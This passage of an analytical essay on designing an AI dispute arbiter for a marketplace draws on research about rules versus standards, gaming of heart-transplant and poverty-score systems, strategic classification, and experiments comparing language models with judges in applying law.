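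The hardness results still hold for large elections, where there are far too many possible ballots for anyone to check. But they describe the hardest cases, and a manipulator needs only one ballot that works in the case at hand. An arbiter's panels are usually small, with a handful of jurors choosing among a few remedies, so an operator shouldn't treat a complicated voting rule as a safeguard.

Uncertainty about the other ballots gives better protection against manipulation. The exhaustive search works because the program has everyone else's votes. In an earlier study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, more than 100,000 small neural networks learned to manipulate elections with limited information, but instant-runoff voting was comparatively difficult to manipulate. An operator can create some of this uncertainty by keeping every ballot sealed until voting closes. The protection weakens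 when the same jurors decide similar cases every week, because a party's software can then predict their votes from past results.

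## Precise rules, broad standards and exceptions

The operator has to write a test for whether a parcel came late enough to deserve a refund, because a strategy-proof procedure can't settle that question. The operator also has to decide how precise to make the test. A rule fixes the outcome in advance by precise conditions, such as "the buyer gets a refund if the parcel arrives more than ten days late." A standard, such as "the buyer gets a refund if the delay was unreasonable," states an aim and leaves its application to judgment.

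Everyone can work out what the rule requires, and a buyer can easily tell whether the arbiter followed it. But a seller can take orders he can't yet fill and deliver everything on the tenth day, even birthday cakes that were needed sooner. The standard would prohibit delivering the cakes late, but it would also encourage late sellers to plead a flood or a sick child, and two arbiters who hear the same plea may disagree about it.

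### What rules and standards cost

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, treated the choice as largely a question of timing. A lawmaker who writes a rule decides once, before anyone acts, what counts as too late, while a standard leaves that to a judge to decide afterwards, case by case. Rules therefore take more work to write, while standards take more work to apply and are harder for people to interpret when they are deciding what to do. This makes rules better suited to situations that come up often and standards to rare ones.

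Let Wᵣ and Wₛ be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and aᵣ and aₛ the costs of applying them to one case. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of cases n is large enough:

n > (Wᵣ − Wₛ) / (aₛ − aᵣ)

Suppose a rule costs $20,000 to research and write and 20 cents a case to apply, while a standard costs $2,000 to write and $2.20 a case to apply. The rule pays for itself after 9,000 cases. A marketplace with 4,500 cases about late parcels a month reaches that number in two months. If it has only 20 disputes a month about antique violins, a detailed rule for violins would take more than 37 years to pay for itself.

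An AI arbiter changes this calculation, because a model can probably judge a file against a standard for little more than it costs to check a rule. If applying the standard costs 30 cents per case, the rule pays for itself only after 180,000 cases. AI therefore makes standards more attractive if only the operator's costs count. However, sellers still have to guess what the standard will require, and the calculation leaves out what parties can gain by working around a rule.

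### Regulatory arbitrage and banks' risk models

Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010) defines the practice as exploiting the gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its legal treatment. The gap exists because lawmakers can't write categories that match the economics exactly. Restructuring a deal to fit a better category costs money, so a party does it only when the saving is larger. The firm of eighteen that split into two firms of nine has to keep two sets of accounts, which is worth doing for a large grant but not for a small one.

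Bank regulation offers an example. A bank must fund part of each loan with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that the owners absorb losses before depositors do. Under the simpler approach, the required capital depends on broad categories, and is €80,000 for a typical loan of €1 million to a company without a credit rating. Basel II, an international agreement that Germany put into effect in 2007, let banks use their own models of the borrower's risk instead. The formula for required capital is precise, but the bank supplies the number that goes into it. If a bank's model halves the loan's risk weight, the bank needs only €40,000.

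Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022) studied the German reform in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Banks moved loans to the new approach in stages, as the regulator approved their models. This let the researchers compare loans under the two approaches at the same time, including loans to the same firm. In a 2016 version of the paper, they reported that the banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new approach defaulted more often and lost more money, yet carried lower risk weights. Banks with more to gain from understating risk understated it more.

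Honest forecasters also underestimated defaults before the financial crisis of 2008, so low estimates alone prove little. But the banks charged higher interest on the loans their models rated as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk. The reform also favoured large banks, which could afford to build models. These banks expanded their lending and took business from smaller ones.

### Donor hearts and mechanical pumps

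In October 2018 the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs organ allocation in the United States, changed how it ranks adults waiting for a heart. It replaced three levels of urgency with six, with status 1 the most urgent. Under the old system, patients with very different risks of dying shared the top levels, and doctors often asked for exceptions. An exception puts a patient at a level whose criteria the patient doesn't meet, because the doctor believes the case is just as urgent. OPTN expected the finer levels to reduce the need for exceptions. It also sent exception requests to reviewers from another region, who would not be competing for the same hearts.

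Many of the new criteria used treatment as a proxy for urgency, since doctors generally save drastic measures for the sickest patients. Patients qualified for status 2 if they met certain thresholds for shock (a dangerous failure of circulation) and had an intra-aortic balloon pump, a device that inflates and deflates in the main artery to help the heart. Patients on high doses of drugs that strengthen the heartbeat qualified for status 3.

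People who commented on the plan in 2016 warned that hospitals would use balloon pumps to move patients up the list, because the pumps are easier to insert than other devices, according to *Amend Adult Heart Status 2 Mechanical Device Requirements* (Carmack, 2023), a briefing for OPTN's board. The committee that drafted the policy found that patients with balloon pumps were about as likely to die waiting as others who would be in status 2, so it kept the pump in that status and tightened the conditions. But those death rates came from patients treated under the old rules.

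The share of patients with a balloon pump at the time of transplant rose from 13% before the 2018 change to nearly 40% afterwards. *Survival trends in heart transplant patients supported on ECMO and IABP* also found an abrupt rise. An early before-and-after comparison, *The Impact of the New Heart Allocation Policy on the Treatment*, found that hospitals justified fewer listings with low-dose heart drugs and more with pumps and exceptions.

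Exceptions increased too, although the policy had aimed to reduce them. In *Use of exception status listing and related outcomes*, Golbus, Ahn and colleagues (2023) followed 19,213 adults who joined the list between November 2015 and September 2021. The share initially listed by exception rose from 3.4% to 17.8%, and the share of heart recipients with exception status rose from 10.0% to 32.3%. Reviewers approved 95.7% of initial requests under the new policy.

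### Gaming or real need?

In the University of Michigan's *Does the new heart transplant allocation policy encourage gaming by providers?*, Jessica Golbus said that the use of some pumps had increased up to fivefold, and that this "may reflect gaming of the system". The timing supports her, because heart patients didn't suddenly become three times as likely to need a balloon pump in the autumn of 2018. Carmack reports that after the change, balloon pump patients died at a rate closer to that of status 3 patients than status 2 patients, as one would expect if hospitals were using the pump on less urgent patients.

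Some hospitals replied that fewer patients were dying because the pumps worked. Death rates alone can't settle this, because patients who never needed the pump survive, and so do patients it saved. OPTN had chosen a proxy that also changes what it is supposed to measure. Still, the pumps' success doesn't explain why their use rose so abruptly when the ranking changed, so incentives probably account for much of the increase.

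The case that hospitals gamed exceptions is weaker. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* (Coemans, Musunuru and colleagues, 2023) compared waiting-list death rates among 17,116 patients. The table shows each group's rate as a multiple of the rate in status 6, the least urgent level.

| Status | Patients who met the criteria | Patients listed by exception |
|---|---|---|
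| 1 | 43.5 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 2.6 | about 4 |
| 4 | 1.3 | about 2 |

Exception patients in the top two levels were somewhat less likely to die than patients who met the criteria, but far more likely to die than patients one level down. In status 3 and status 4, exception patients were in more danger than patients who met the criteria. Coemans and colleagues conclude that exception patients were placed at roughly the right level. Golbus and colleagues also found that exception patients after 2018 had weaker hearts, by several measurements, than those before it. The opposite would be more likely if hospitals had mainly been requesting exceptions for healthier people.

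Neither study could examine why doctors requested particular exceptions, and averages can hide a minority of unjustified requests. Ahn, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) found in *High Rate of Transplantation Before Review of Status Exception Requests* that hospitals requested exceptions for anywhere from 0% to 100% of their patients, with a median of 25.9%. Small hospitals can reach such extremes by chance, but the differences between hospitals were statistically significant overall.

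Ahn and colleagues found clearer evidence of a fault in the review. A patient gets the higher status as soon as the hospital submits the request, but the review board receives the paperwork a median of three days later. Between October 2018 and May 2025, hospitals requested exceptions for 11,508 patients, and 3,007 of them (26.1%) received a heart before the board received the request. The boards approved 96.9% of all requests, but 174 patients received hearts on requests that the boards later denied.

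Ahn and colleagues estimated what status those 174 patients would otherwise have had. Of the 86 who received hearts at status 2, 67 would have been at status 4 or 6. The researchers calculated that OPTN could have offered the 163 hearts with full matching records to 11,374 other patients first. That figure overstates the harm, since each heart could have gone to only one person. Within six weeks, 163 of the 11,374 (1.4%) died or became too ill to stay on the list, but nobody can tell how many of them would have been saved by one of those hearts.

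The usual argument for granting the status first is that a very sick patient might die during the review. Ahn and colleagues found that 1.1% of the patients died or became too ill for a transplant before the board received the request. They want boards to review requests in advance, but they would keep exceptions because six levels can't describe every patient. For example, patients whose immune systems would reject most donor hearts may need a higher priority to find a suitable one.

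### What OPTN changed afterwards

OPTN's heart committee considered moving the balloon pump to status 3 but decided against it because this would have penalised patients for whom the pump was the right treatment. Instead, it proposed that hospitals must try heart-strengthening drugs in the seven days before inserting the pump and show by three measurements that the drugs failed to stabilise the patient. To keep the patient in status 2, the hospital must show every 14 days that it tried and failed to remove the support. Emergencies are exempt from the drug requirement. The board approved the change on December 4, 2023, according to OPTN's notice of the same title (2023).

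By Carmack's figures, the new rule would have excluded many past patients. Of 2,206 listings at status 2 with a balloon pump in the first three years, between 65% and 83% had no record of the required drugs. Some of those patients may still have deserved the status, since hospitals had no reason to try or record a treatment that the old rule didn't ask for.

Three of the committee's drafting decisions would be useful elsewhere. It applied the drug requirement to other pumps that doctors can insert through a blood vessel, so that hospitals couldn't avoid the requirement by switching devices. It left out artificial hearts and other devices that require major surgery, because it judged that nobody would implant one just to improve a patient's ranking. And when hospitals pointed out that the drugs give some patients a dangerous heart rhythm, it wrote that case into the rule. Handling those patients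 through exceptions would have increased the number of exception requests, which the committee already considered too high.

The new rule still depends partly on what the doctor chooses to do. Several people asked the committee to specify how long a hospital must try the drugs, but it left this to the doctors, so a hospital could keep the attempt short. A score based on blood tests would be harder to influence. Coemans and colleagues note that France has ranked heart patients largely this way since 2018. American researchers have since developed a similar score.

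OPTN (2025) scheduled the pump rule for mid-September 2025, nine years after the first warnings, and fixing exceptions took even longer. In July 2025, the heart committee heard that exceptions accounted for over 60% of status 1 assignments and more than half of status 2 assignments. In August, members complained that hospitals faced no consequences for misusing exceptions, and proposed advance review and a single national board, according to OPTN's minutes (2025). OPTN's agenda (2025) shows that the committee was still planning its project on exceptions that December.

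### How AI models apply rules and standards

The doctors OPTN relied on to judge exceptions approved nearly all of them. An AI arbiter might be stricter. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had earlier given to 61 US federal judges. A woman has been badly injured in a car her friend was driving, and a court has valued her pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law has no cap. The judge must decide which state's law applies.

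The experiment had a 2×2×2 design, which means that it varied three things with two versions of each:

- The test: a Wyoming court must follow a rule and apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A South Dakota court must follow a standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both people lived.
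- The place: the accident happened in Kansas and both people lived in Nebraska, or the reverse.
- Sympathy: either the injured woman or the driver was the more likeable. For instance, a party might be a paramedic or a drug dealer.

Posner and Saran ran each of the eight versions 25 times. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state in all 200 runs, whereas the judges had done so 52% of the time. Neither GPT-5 nor the judges favoured the more likeable party. But the judges seemed to dislike the cap, which they applied in 31% of cases although the law called for it in 46%. They may have thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman most of her compensation.

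Posner and Saran doubt that all these departures were errors. The South Dakota standard lists several factors, including the place of injury, and they think it allows a judge to choose the law of the state where the injury happened. One judge did so after listing the Kansas connections, such as the hospital treatment and the car rental. Some legal scholars would add that judges improve the law by departing from it when it produces injustice. If the judges were using discretion that the law gave them, the real gap between them and GPT-5 is smaller than the difference between 52% and 100%.

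The 200 runs are also more like one judge deciding the same case repeatedly than like 200 judges each deciding it once. Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5, but Llama 4 Maverick followed the law in 75% of runs and GPT-4.1 in only 50%. GPT-4.1 applied the standard correctly every time and the rule incorrectly every time, apparently because it always chose the state where the parties lived. An operator who checked only the overall score could mistake this pattern for guessing. Newer models have replaced all of these.

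An earlier experiment did find judges responding to sympathy. In Posner and Saran (2026), *Judge AI*, GPT-4o decided a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had already decided. The judges were more likely to side with a sympathetic defendant, while GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, much as law students had. Posner and Saran tried and failed to prompt it to decide more like the judges. In a lecture reported in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" and suggested that such consistency might be a weakness.

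In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) tested the conflict between law and justice more broadly. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The humans balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking them for reasons or giving them precedents made little difference. Prompting them to consider sympathy made them somewhat less rigid, though still far more rigid than people.

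### What a literal arbiter might miss

These results are encouraging for an operator who worries about pleading, because a seller who missed a deadline probably won't sway a literal arbiter with a sad story if the operator has told it to follow the rules. But the same literalness may help a seller who has arranged the facts to fit the rules. An arbiter that looks only at the wording wouldn't require a signature from the seller who split a $360 coffee machine into two orders to stay under the $200 threshold.

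Neither Posner and Saran nor Katz and Zamir tested this directly. In the car accident case, nobody had moved the crash to another state to get a better law. A model that follows the law faithfully might also follow an anti-abuse clause faithfully, since the clause would be part of the law. The experiments therefore give a reason to check whether AI arbiters can recognise loopholes, but they don't show that AI arbiters can't.

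An operator can test the arbiter with matched case files. In the first, a seller ships one machine in one box under two orders. In the second, two items leave different warehouses on different days. Both files meet the rule's wording, but the arbiter should treat only the first as a single order. The third file is the same as the first, except that the seller is caring for a sick parent, which shouldn't change the result.

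The wording of the instructions probably matters too. Katz and Zamir's results suggest that "apply the rules, but be fair" is risky, because a model may follow one half of the instruction and ignore the other. It would be safer to make the question of purpose a separate step in the rules, with its own conditions and a few worked examples.

Giving an AI arbiter a standard may also protect less against gaming than it seems to. Standards discourage gaming partly because nobody knows exactly what they allow. GPT-5 gave the same answer in all 100 of its South Dakota runs for a given pair of home states, although Posner and Saran think the standard allows another. When a model is that consistent, the standard becomes an unwritten rule that frequent sellers can learn. Priest's reworded complaints showed that models are not always so consistent, but inconsistency is a poor defence against gaming.

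### Three designs for the marketplace

Suppose that strictly applying the marketplace's signature rule produces the wrong result in 350 disputes a month. In 300 of them, the seller split an order to avoid the signature requirement and the parcel is missing, so the buyer wrongly loses. In the other 50, the parcel arrived but the courier had stopped collecting signatures during a strike, so an honest seller wrongly loses. The operator can keep the rule as it is, add an anti-abuse clause, or allow a limited number of exceptions.

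The anti-abuse clause lets the arbiter treat split orders as one if the split has no purpose except to avoid the signature. Suppose the arbiter catches 80% of the 300 sellers who did this. Another 100 sellers split their orders for honest reasons and delivered them, and the arbiter wrongly applies the clause to 5% of these sellers. The clause then corrects 240 errors and adds five.

A seller without a signature can request an exception, and at most 60 are granted a month. The 50 honest sellers apply, and so do 150 sellers whose parcels really are missing. If a careful reviewer would approve 90% of the honest requests and 20% of the others, there would be 75 approvals. If the cap cuts both groups in proportion, 36 honest and 24 undeserving sellers get an exception. A lax reviewer who approves about 96% of all requests, as the heart reviewers did, fills the cap with 15 honest and 45 undeserving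 sellers.

| Design | Buyers who wrongly lose | Sellers who wrongly lose | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule only | 300 | 50 | 350 |
| Rule and anti-abuse clause | 60 | 55 | 115 |
| Rule and capped exceptions, careful review | 324 | 14 | 338 |
| Rule and capped exceptions, lax review | 345 | 35 | 380 |

The clause does best in this example because far more sellers avoid the rule than are treated too harshly by it. If 50 sellers avoided the rule and 300 were treated too harshly, exceptions would help more, provided the cap was high enough. An operator should therefore count both kinds of error before choosing. It could have people decide a random sample of disputes based on the rule's purpose, then compare their decisions with the arbiter's.

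With lax review, exceptions produce more errors than the rule alone. Without the cap there would be even more, 446, so the cap limits the damage from poor review. But it also turns away honest sellers, and with careful review it slightly increases total errors, from 335 to 338. A monthly cap also rewards whoever applies first, which frequent sellers would learn to do. Limiting each seller's exceptions to a share of its disputes would be fairer.

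The clause has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. Every buyer who loses to a seller with two orders now has a reason to allege abuse, and the arbiter has to examine all 400 split orders to find the 300. Honest sellers also lose some certainty, but the operator can restore most of it by publishing examples of acceptable splits and by letting a seller explain before the arbiter applies the clause. The 5% of honest sellers whom the arbiter misjudges in the example would still need to appeal.

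If the operator allows exceptions, it should decide each request before the seller gets the benefit. The marketplace can do this more easily than a hospital, because it can hold the money for a few days without endangering anyone. Advance review can work even for organs. Ahn and colleagues report that a national board for liver patients, set up in 2019, made decisions faster and approved fewer requests, with no effect on deaths among those waiting.

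The operator should also record why it grants each exception. If forty sellers in a month cite the same courier strike, the operator can replace case-by-case judgments with a rule that accepts the courier's ordinary scan for parcels sent during the strike. Honest sellers then don't have to apply for an exception, and dishonest ones can't use the strike as an excuse to get one.

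## How much of the rules to publish

When the marketplace starts accepting an ordinary scan for parcels sent during a courier strike, it needs to tell honest sellers, or they will keep applying for exceptions. Dishonest sellers will also learn from the notice which week to give as the shipping date when a parcel goes missing. Publishing almost any rule helps both groups, but parties can't comply with a rule they don't know about or contest a decision that misapplied it.

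An operator can publish some of its rules and withhold others. It could tell buyers which evidence counts, how much weight each piece gets, what total wins a refund, or which patterns make the arbiter suspect a fake. Some of this information is far more useful to honest parties than to cheats, and some is far more useful to cheats.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began using a score to decide which households were poor enough for social programmes. Municipal officials interviewed families about their housing, schooling, work and possessions, and a computer program turned the answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families who scored 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality chose when to hold interviews and processed the answers itself.

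Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003. In the records from before 1998, the number of people did not clearly jump at the eligibility cutoff. Some time after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, many more people scored just under the cutoff than just over it, and the gap grew in the following years.

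Anyone who knew the formula could see how little it took to qualify. According to the weights that Camacho and Conover list in an appendix, a tiled floor added 5.87 points and a dirt floor added none. An official who recorded a tiled floor as dirt could lower a family's score from 52 to just over 46.

Camacho and Conover also searched for families whose answers almost exactly matched another family's in the same municipality and month. Where such matches were unusually common, they flagged the people involved, about 415,000. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with 50% of people in a national household survey from 1993. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day and gave them all a score of 31. Their records listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor and data entry clerk, which suggests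 that officials falsified the answers, rather than families copying their neighbours. When the researchers recalculated scores from the recorded answers, most matched the scores on file, so the cheats had usually changed the answers rather than the scores.

The researchers tested several innocent explanations for the jump in scores just below 47. They counted some 16 billion possible combinations of answers and found no jump there, which suggests that the formula doesn't produce one by itself. Household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which nobody gained by looking poor, showed no jump either, which counts against the recession of 1999 as the cause. Municipalities had not shifted their interviews towards poorer neighbourhoods, as they might have if they had become better at finding poor families. A recession or better targeting would in any case move the whole curve to the left, and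 probably wouldn't create a sharp drop at exactly 47.

Mayors had a motive, because families who gained health insurance might vote for them in return. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which Camacho and Conover also report in the version published in 2011. In the 2010 version, they measured competition by how narrowly the winner had beaten the runner-up in the previous election. Where competition was one standard deviation higher, the jump was 0.18 standard deviations larger in the six months before the next election, but no different at other times. Local monitoring seems to have made less difference. The jump was only about 0.03 to 0.06 standard deviations smaller in municipalities with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation, and these municipalities may have differed in other ways.

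The researchers roughly estimate that officials changed the scores of three million people, a number equal to a third of those who should have qualified. Some of the people whose scores were changed may have had real needs that the score didn't measure, so not all of the money was necessarily wasted.

Colombia's experience gives only limited support for keeping a formula secret. The government gave the formula to the people who entered the data, and they committed fraud mostly by recording false answers. At about the same time, the public was also learning that an interview alone didn't qualify a family, which made a low score more valuable to voters. Before that, some mayors had held more interviews ahead of elections. In 2003 the government introduced a new questionnaire and kept the new formula secret. But a family can guess without seeing the weights that a dirt floor looks poorer than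 a tiled one, and Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found individuals manipulating that census as well.

### What a higher pass mark costs honest people

If an operator publishes its rule and expects people to fake their way past it, it can set the bar higher to compensate. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, modelled this as a game with two moves. The decision-maker publishes a rule f, which accepts or rejects people on the basis of their features. A person with features x can then change them to y at a cost c(x, y). If acceptance is worth V, she picks the y that maximises

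V·f(y) − c(x, y)

where f(y) is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. The decision-maker wants the result to match what people deserved before they changed anything.

Suppose the marketplace pays reliable sellers immediately and makes the others wait two weeks. It gives each seller a reliability score, and sellers with a true score of 70 or more deserve early payment. Early payment is worth 10 units to any seller, and each extra point costs 1 unit in fake reviews. If the pass mark is 70, a seller with a true score of 63 spends 7 units to gain 10. A seller at 60 breaks even, and if she fakes too, everyone from 60 up passes.

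Raising the mark to 80 selects the right sellers again, because only those with a true score of at least 70 can afford to reach it. But a seller at 74, who deserves early payment, has to buy six points' worth of fake reviews to get it. The table assumes one seller at each whole score from 50 to 99, so 30 of the 50 deserve to pass.

| Pass mark | Undeserving sellers who pass | Deserving sellers who must pay | Total cost to deserving sellers |
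|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 75 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 80 | 0 | 10 | 55 |

Raising the mark to 75 excludes five undeserving sellers and leaves the deserving ones 15 units worse off. Raising it further to 80 excludes five more but leaves the deserving ones another 40 units worse off. If paying an undeserving seller early does only modest harm, the operator should probably stop at 75.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, proved that this conflict arises under a broad class of cost functions. If a rule is more accurate under gaming than the rule the decision-maker would use if nobody gamed, it also raises the average cost to qualified people of getting accepted, which they call the social burden. Earlier work had mostly looked for the most accurate rule, which in their model also has the highest social burden of any rule worth considering.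 They recommend weighing accuracy against social burden, which will often mean choosing an intermediate mark.

The burden can also fall unequally. Suppose some sellers have to spend 2 units per point. With the mark at 80, they can add only five points, so those with true scores from 70 to 74 lose a benefit they deserve. Milli and colleagues show that disadvantaged groups can bear more of the burden, and that the gap between groups widens as the decision-maker becomes more accurate.

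To choose the right mark, the operator needs only a rough estimate of what parties give up by faking. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using a crude model of what spammers lose by changing their messages. The method beat a standard classifier even when the model was substantially wrong and there was only a little gaming.

The advice changes if the extra points reflect real improvement. A seller who spends 7 units on stronger boxes, and whose parcels then stop arriving broken, has gone from 63 to 70 honestly. Publishing the mark has then served its purpose, and raising it to 80 would only make good sellers spend more. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) makes the same distinction. Someone who exercises because an insurer reads her fitness tracker becomes healthier, while someone who straps the tracker to a dog changes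 only the reading. An operator should therefore look for features that are easier to improve honestly than to fake.

### The dispute over secrecy

Bambauer and Zarsky treat secrecy as one of several defences against gaming. A designer can also collect more data, make the model more complex, change it often, or rely on features that people can't easily alter. They ask how each defence affects people's autonomy, the accuracy of decisions, the distribution of gains and losses, and the amount of wasted effort, but they don't rank the defences.

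Their point about distribution is the best reason to worry about openness. Gaming takes information, time and money, so the people who benefit from a published rule may not be the ones who needed to know it. They give the example of police who stop cars on known drug routes. Large smuggling rings learn where the police wait and drive around them, while innocent drivers have little reason to find out. The police then stop more innocent people and petty criminals. But the smugglers in this example learned from experience, without needing a published list. Secrecy can favour the same people, because those who have dealt with a system the most know the most about it.

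Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that governments and companies exaggerate the threat. In their view, disclosure can't cause serious harm through gaming unless four conditions hold:

- The decision relies on weak proxies, which are only loosely tied to what the decision-maker cares about.
- The disclosure concerns features that people can change.
- Changing them, in whatever combination is needed, costs less than the better decision is worth.
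- The change improves the score without making the person more deserving.

Cofone and Strandburg add that an operator can usually disclose part of a system safely. Banks, for example, tell borrowers which features they consider but not the exact weights. Canadian banks can be open about how they assess mortgages because income and employment are hard to fake. Cofone and Strandburg also suspect that some operators use the threat of gaming as an excuse to hide a weak or biased proxy when they could have found a better one. A software company that screens applicants by their magazine subscriptions has reason to hide this. If it switches to grades in programming courses, it can disclose that, and some applicants will respond by learning to program.

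An operator that wants to keep something secret should have to show that all four conditions hold. Colombia's score met them, at least for the officials who recorded the answers. But two of Cofone and Strandburg's reasons for not worrying much about gaming are weaker for an AI arbiter. They expect false data to be a minor problem because decision-makers can get their data from third parties. In Colombia a third party, the municipality, supplied the data, and it had its own reasons to lie. On the marketplace, much of the evidence comes from the buyer, as photographs.

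They also expect complex models to be hard to game, because a person would have to understand how the many features combine and then change several at once. That was a reasonable view in 2019, but a frequent seller can now use an AI system to find what wins by trial and error. Hardt and colleagues had already warned that secrecy "is not a robust solution", since information leaks and outsiders can often learn a rule from its results, though they allowed that secrecy might be necessary in some cases.

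### Publishing after a delay

Delayed publication seems like a sensible compromise. The operator keeps the current rule secret and publishes it once it is replaced, so outsiders can check past decisions. Universities do something similar when they publish last year's cutoff scores.

Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, found that this can backfire. In their model, people can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of earlier ones. If hₜ is the rule in round t, their guess about it is proportional to

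hₜ₋₁ + γhₜ₋₂ + γ²hₜ₋₃ + …

where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much weight people give to older rules. The decision-maker corrects its rule as it discovers its mistakes. Shao and colleagues proved that hiding the current rule can multiply the number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), which is ten if γ is 0.9. In other settings, the multiplier is the largest number of different true situations that people can disguise as the same one.

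This is because hiding the rule also hides information from the decision-maker. Someone who can see the current rule and can't meet it has no reason to change, so the decision-maker sees her as she really is. Someone aiming at last year's rule may disguise herself and still be rejected, and the decision-maker then learns much less from her case. These results describe the worst case for decision-makers that don't randomise and could in principle find a perfect rule. They don't predict what would happen on a real marketplace, but they undermine the idea that delaying publication is automatically safer than openness.

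Delaying publication also hides little if the rule rarely changes, because cheats can learn almost everything about this year's version from last year's. If the rule changes often, honest parties prepare for the wrong version. Delayed publication is better suited to retired methods of detecting fakes, which honest parties never needed to follow.

### Choosing the test at random

The arbiter can also publish several tests and choose one at random for each case. Suppose a false refund claim is worth $100 and the arbiter has two tests for damage, each of which costs $60 to fake. If it always uses the same test, a cheat spends $60 and makes $40. If it tosses a coin, a cheat who prepares for one test wins half the time and loses $10 on average, and one who prepares for both loses $20. Cheating then loses money on average even if the cheat knows exactly how the system works.

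This helps only when faking is moderately expensive. If each test costs less than $50 to fake, a party gains by faking both, and if each costs more than $100, it wouldn't have faked even a single known test. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, found a similar pattern in experiments on three datasets. A random choice between two decision trees beat the best single tree when gaming was moderately difficult, and adding more trees helped little. They also proved that the best random mix of rules is never worse than the best single rule, because a "mix" can put all its weight on one rule.

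Geary and Gouk also compared randomisation with secrecy. Hiding a single fixed rule sometimes worked better when people acted alone, but lost its advantage once they pooled a few observations. A published random mix kept its advantage because observation can't reveal the next draw. On the marketplace, a seller with three hundred disputes a month has plenty of observations without pooling.

The operator has to keep the same draw throughout a case. If the cheat who prepared for one test could withdraw the claim and file it again, two attempts would give her a 75% chance of winning, and she would make $15 on average. Randomisation can also conflict with a promise to decide identical cases identically, because two honest buyers with the same evidence may get different results if one of them draws a test she fails. A buyer who fails should therefore be able to offer other proof to a human reviewer.

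Random audits avoid part of this problem, because the same rule applies to every case and the arbiter only checks some cases more thoroughly. But an audit is a weak deterrent if a cheat who is caught loses only the claim. If the arbiter audits 10% of claims and always catches the fakes among them, a false $100 claim is still worth $90 on average. Getting caught would have to cost the cheat another $900, perhaps through the loss of a valuable account, to cancel that expected gain.

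### Reasons the arbiter has to give

The law often settles part of the question. Cofone and Strandburg explain that in the United States, lenders must tell rejected applicants something about the basis for the decision, and due process requires government bodies to explain theirs. Bambauer and Zarsky add that police have to document and explain their grounds for an arrest and for most stops and searches, so they can't realistically keep those grounds secret. But freedom of information law lets agencies withhold law enforcement tactics. Employers and landlords generally don't have to disclose their criteria, although the law forbids them to use some, such as race. An operator therefore needs to check which duties apply to its decisions before it relies on keeping its rules secret.

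Even where no law requires reasons, an appeal is little use without them. If the marketplace tells a buyer only that her evidence was "insufficient", she can't know whether to send a clearer photograph or the courier's receipt. It could instead tell her that the photograph doesn't appear to show the item she ordered, which gives her something specific to answer. It doesn't have to add that the arbiter noticed because the same image appeared in a claim against another shop, unless that match decided the case. If it did, she needs to be told, because somebody else may have stolen her photograph.

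The reasons an arbiter gives for its rulings reveal information about how it decides, and parties who appear often collect more of them. This is a drawback of allowing appeals, but the operator can limit it by stating which fact was missing or doubtful without describing how the arbiter measures doubt.

### Comparing the options

| Option | What it protects | Whom it harms |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | Compliance, appeals and outside checks on the arbiter | Honest opponents and claimants, if the evidence is cheap to fake |
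| Publish the standards but not the detection signals | Compliance and appeals, with less help for fakers | Honest parties who set off a signal they can't see |
| Publish after a delay | Outside checks on past decisions | Honest parties who prepare for an outdated rule |
| Randomise tests or audits | Deterrence, even when parties know the system | Honest parties who draw a test they fail or wait for an audit |
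| Use features that are costly to fake | Accuracy, even with full publication | Honest parties who lack the feature or can't afford it |

Full publication, which Community Notes comes close to with its open code and data, is best when parties can't easily change the features that matter. An operator can make those features harder to manipulate by using better evidence, such as a parcel's weight in the courier's own records, which is harder for a buyer to fake than a photograph. Difficulty alone doesn't prevent gaming, though, as hospitals' growing use of balloon pumps for heart patients showed. And an arbiter that relied on features nobody can change, such as postcodes and education (Bambauer and Zarsky's examples), would be judging people by their circumstances instead of their conduct.

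The marketplace should probably publish its standards, keep its detection signals secret and audit some claims at random. Buyers and sellers should be able to read what each side has to prove, which evidence counts and who wins if the evidence is evenly balanced, along with some worked examples. The operator can withhold details such as how closely two photographs must match before the arbiter flags them. But a secret signal should only trigger a further check, never decide a case. If the arbiter flags a buyer's photograph, it can ask her for a short video of the damaged item next to its order slip, and pay the refund if she provides it.

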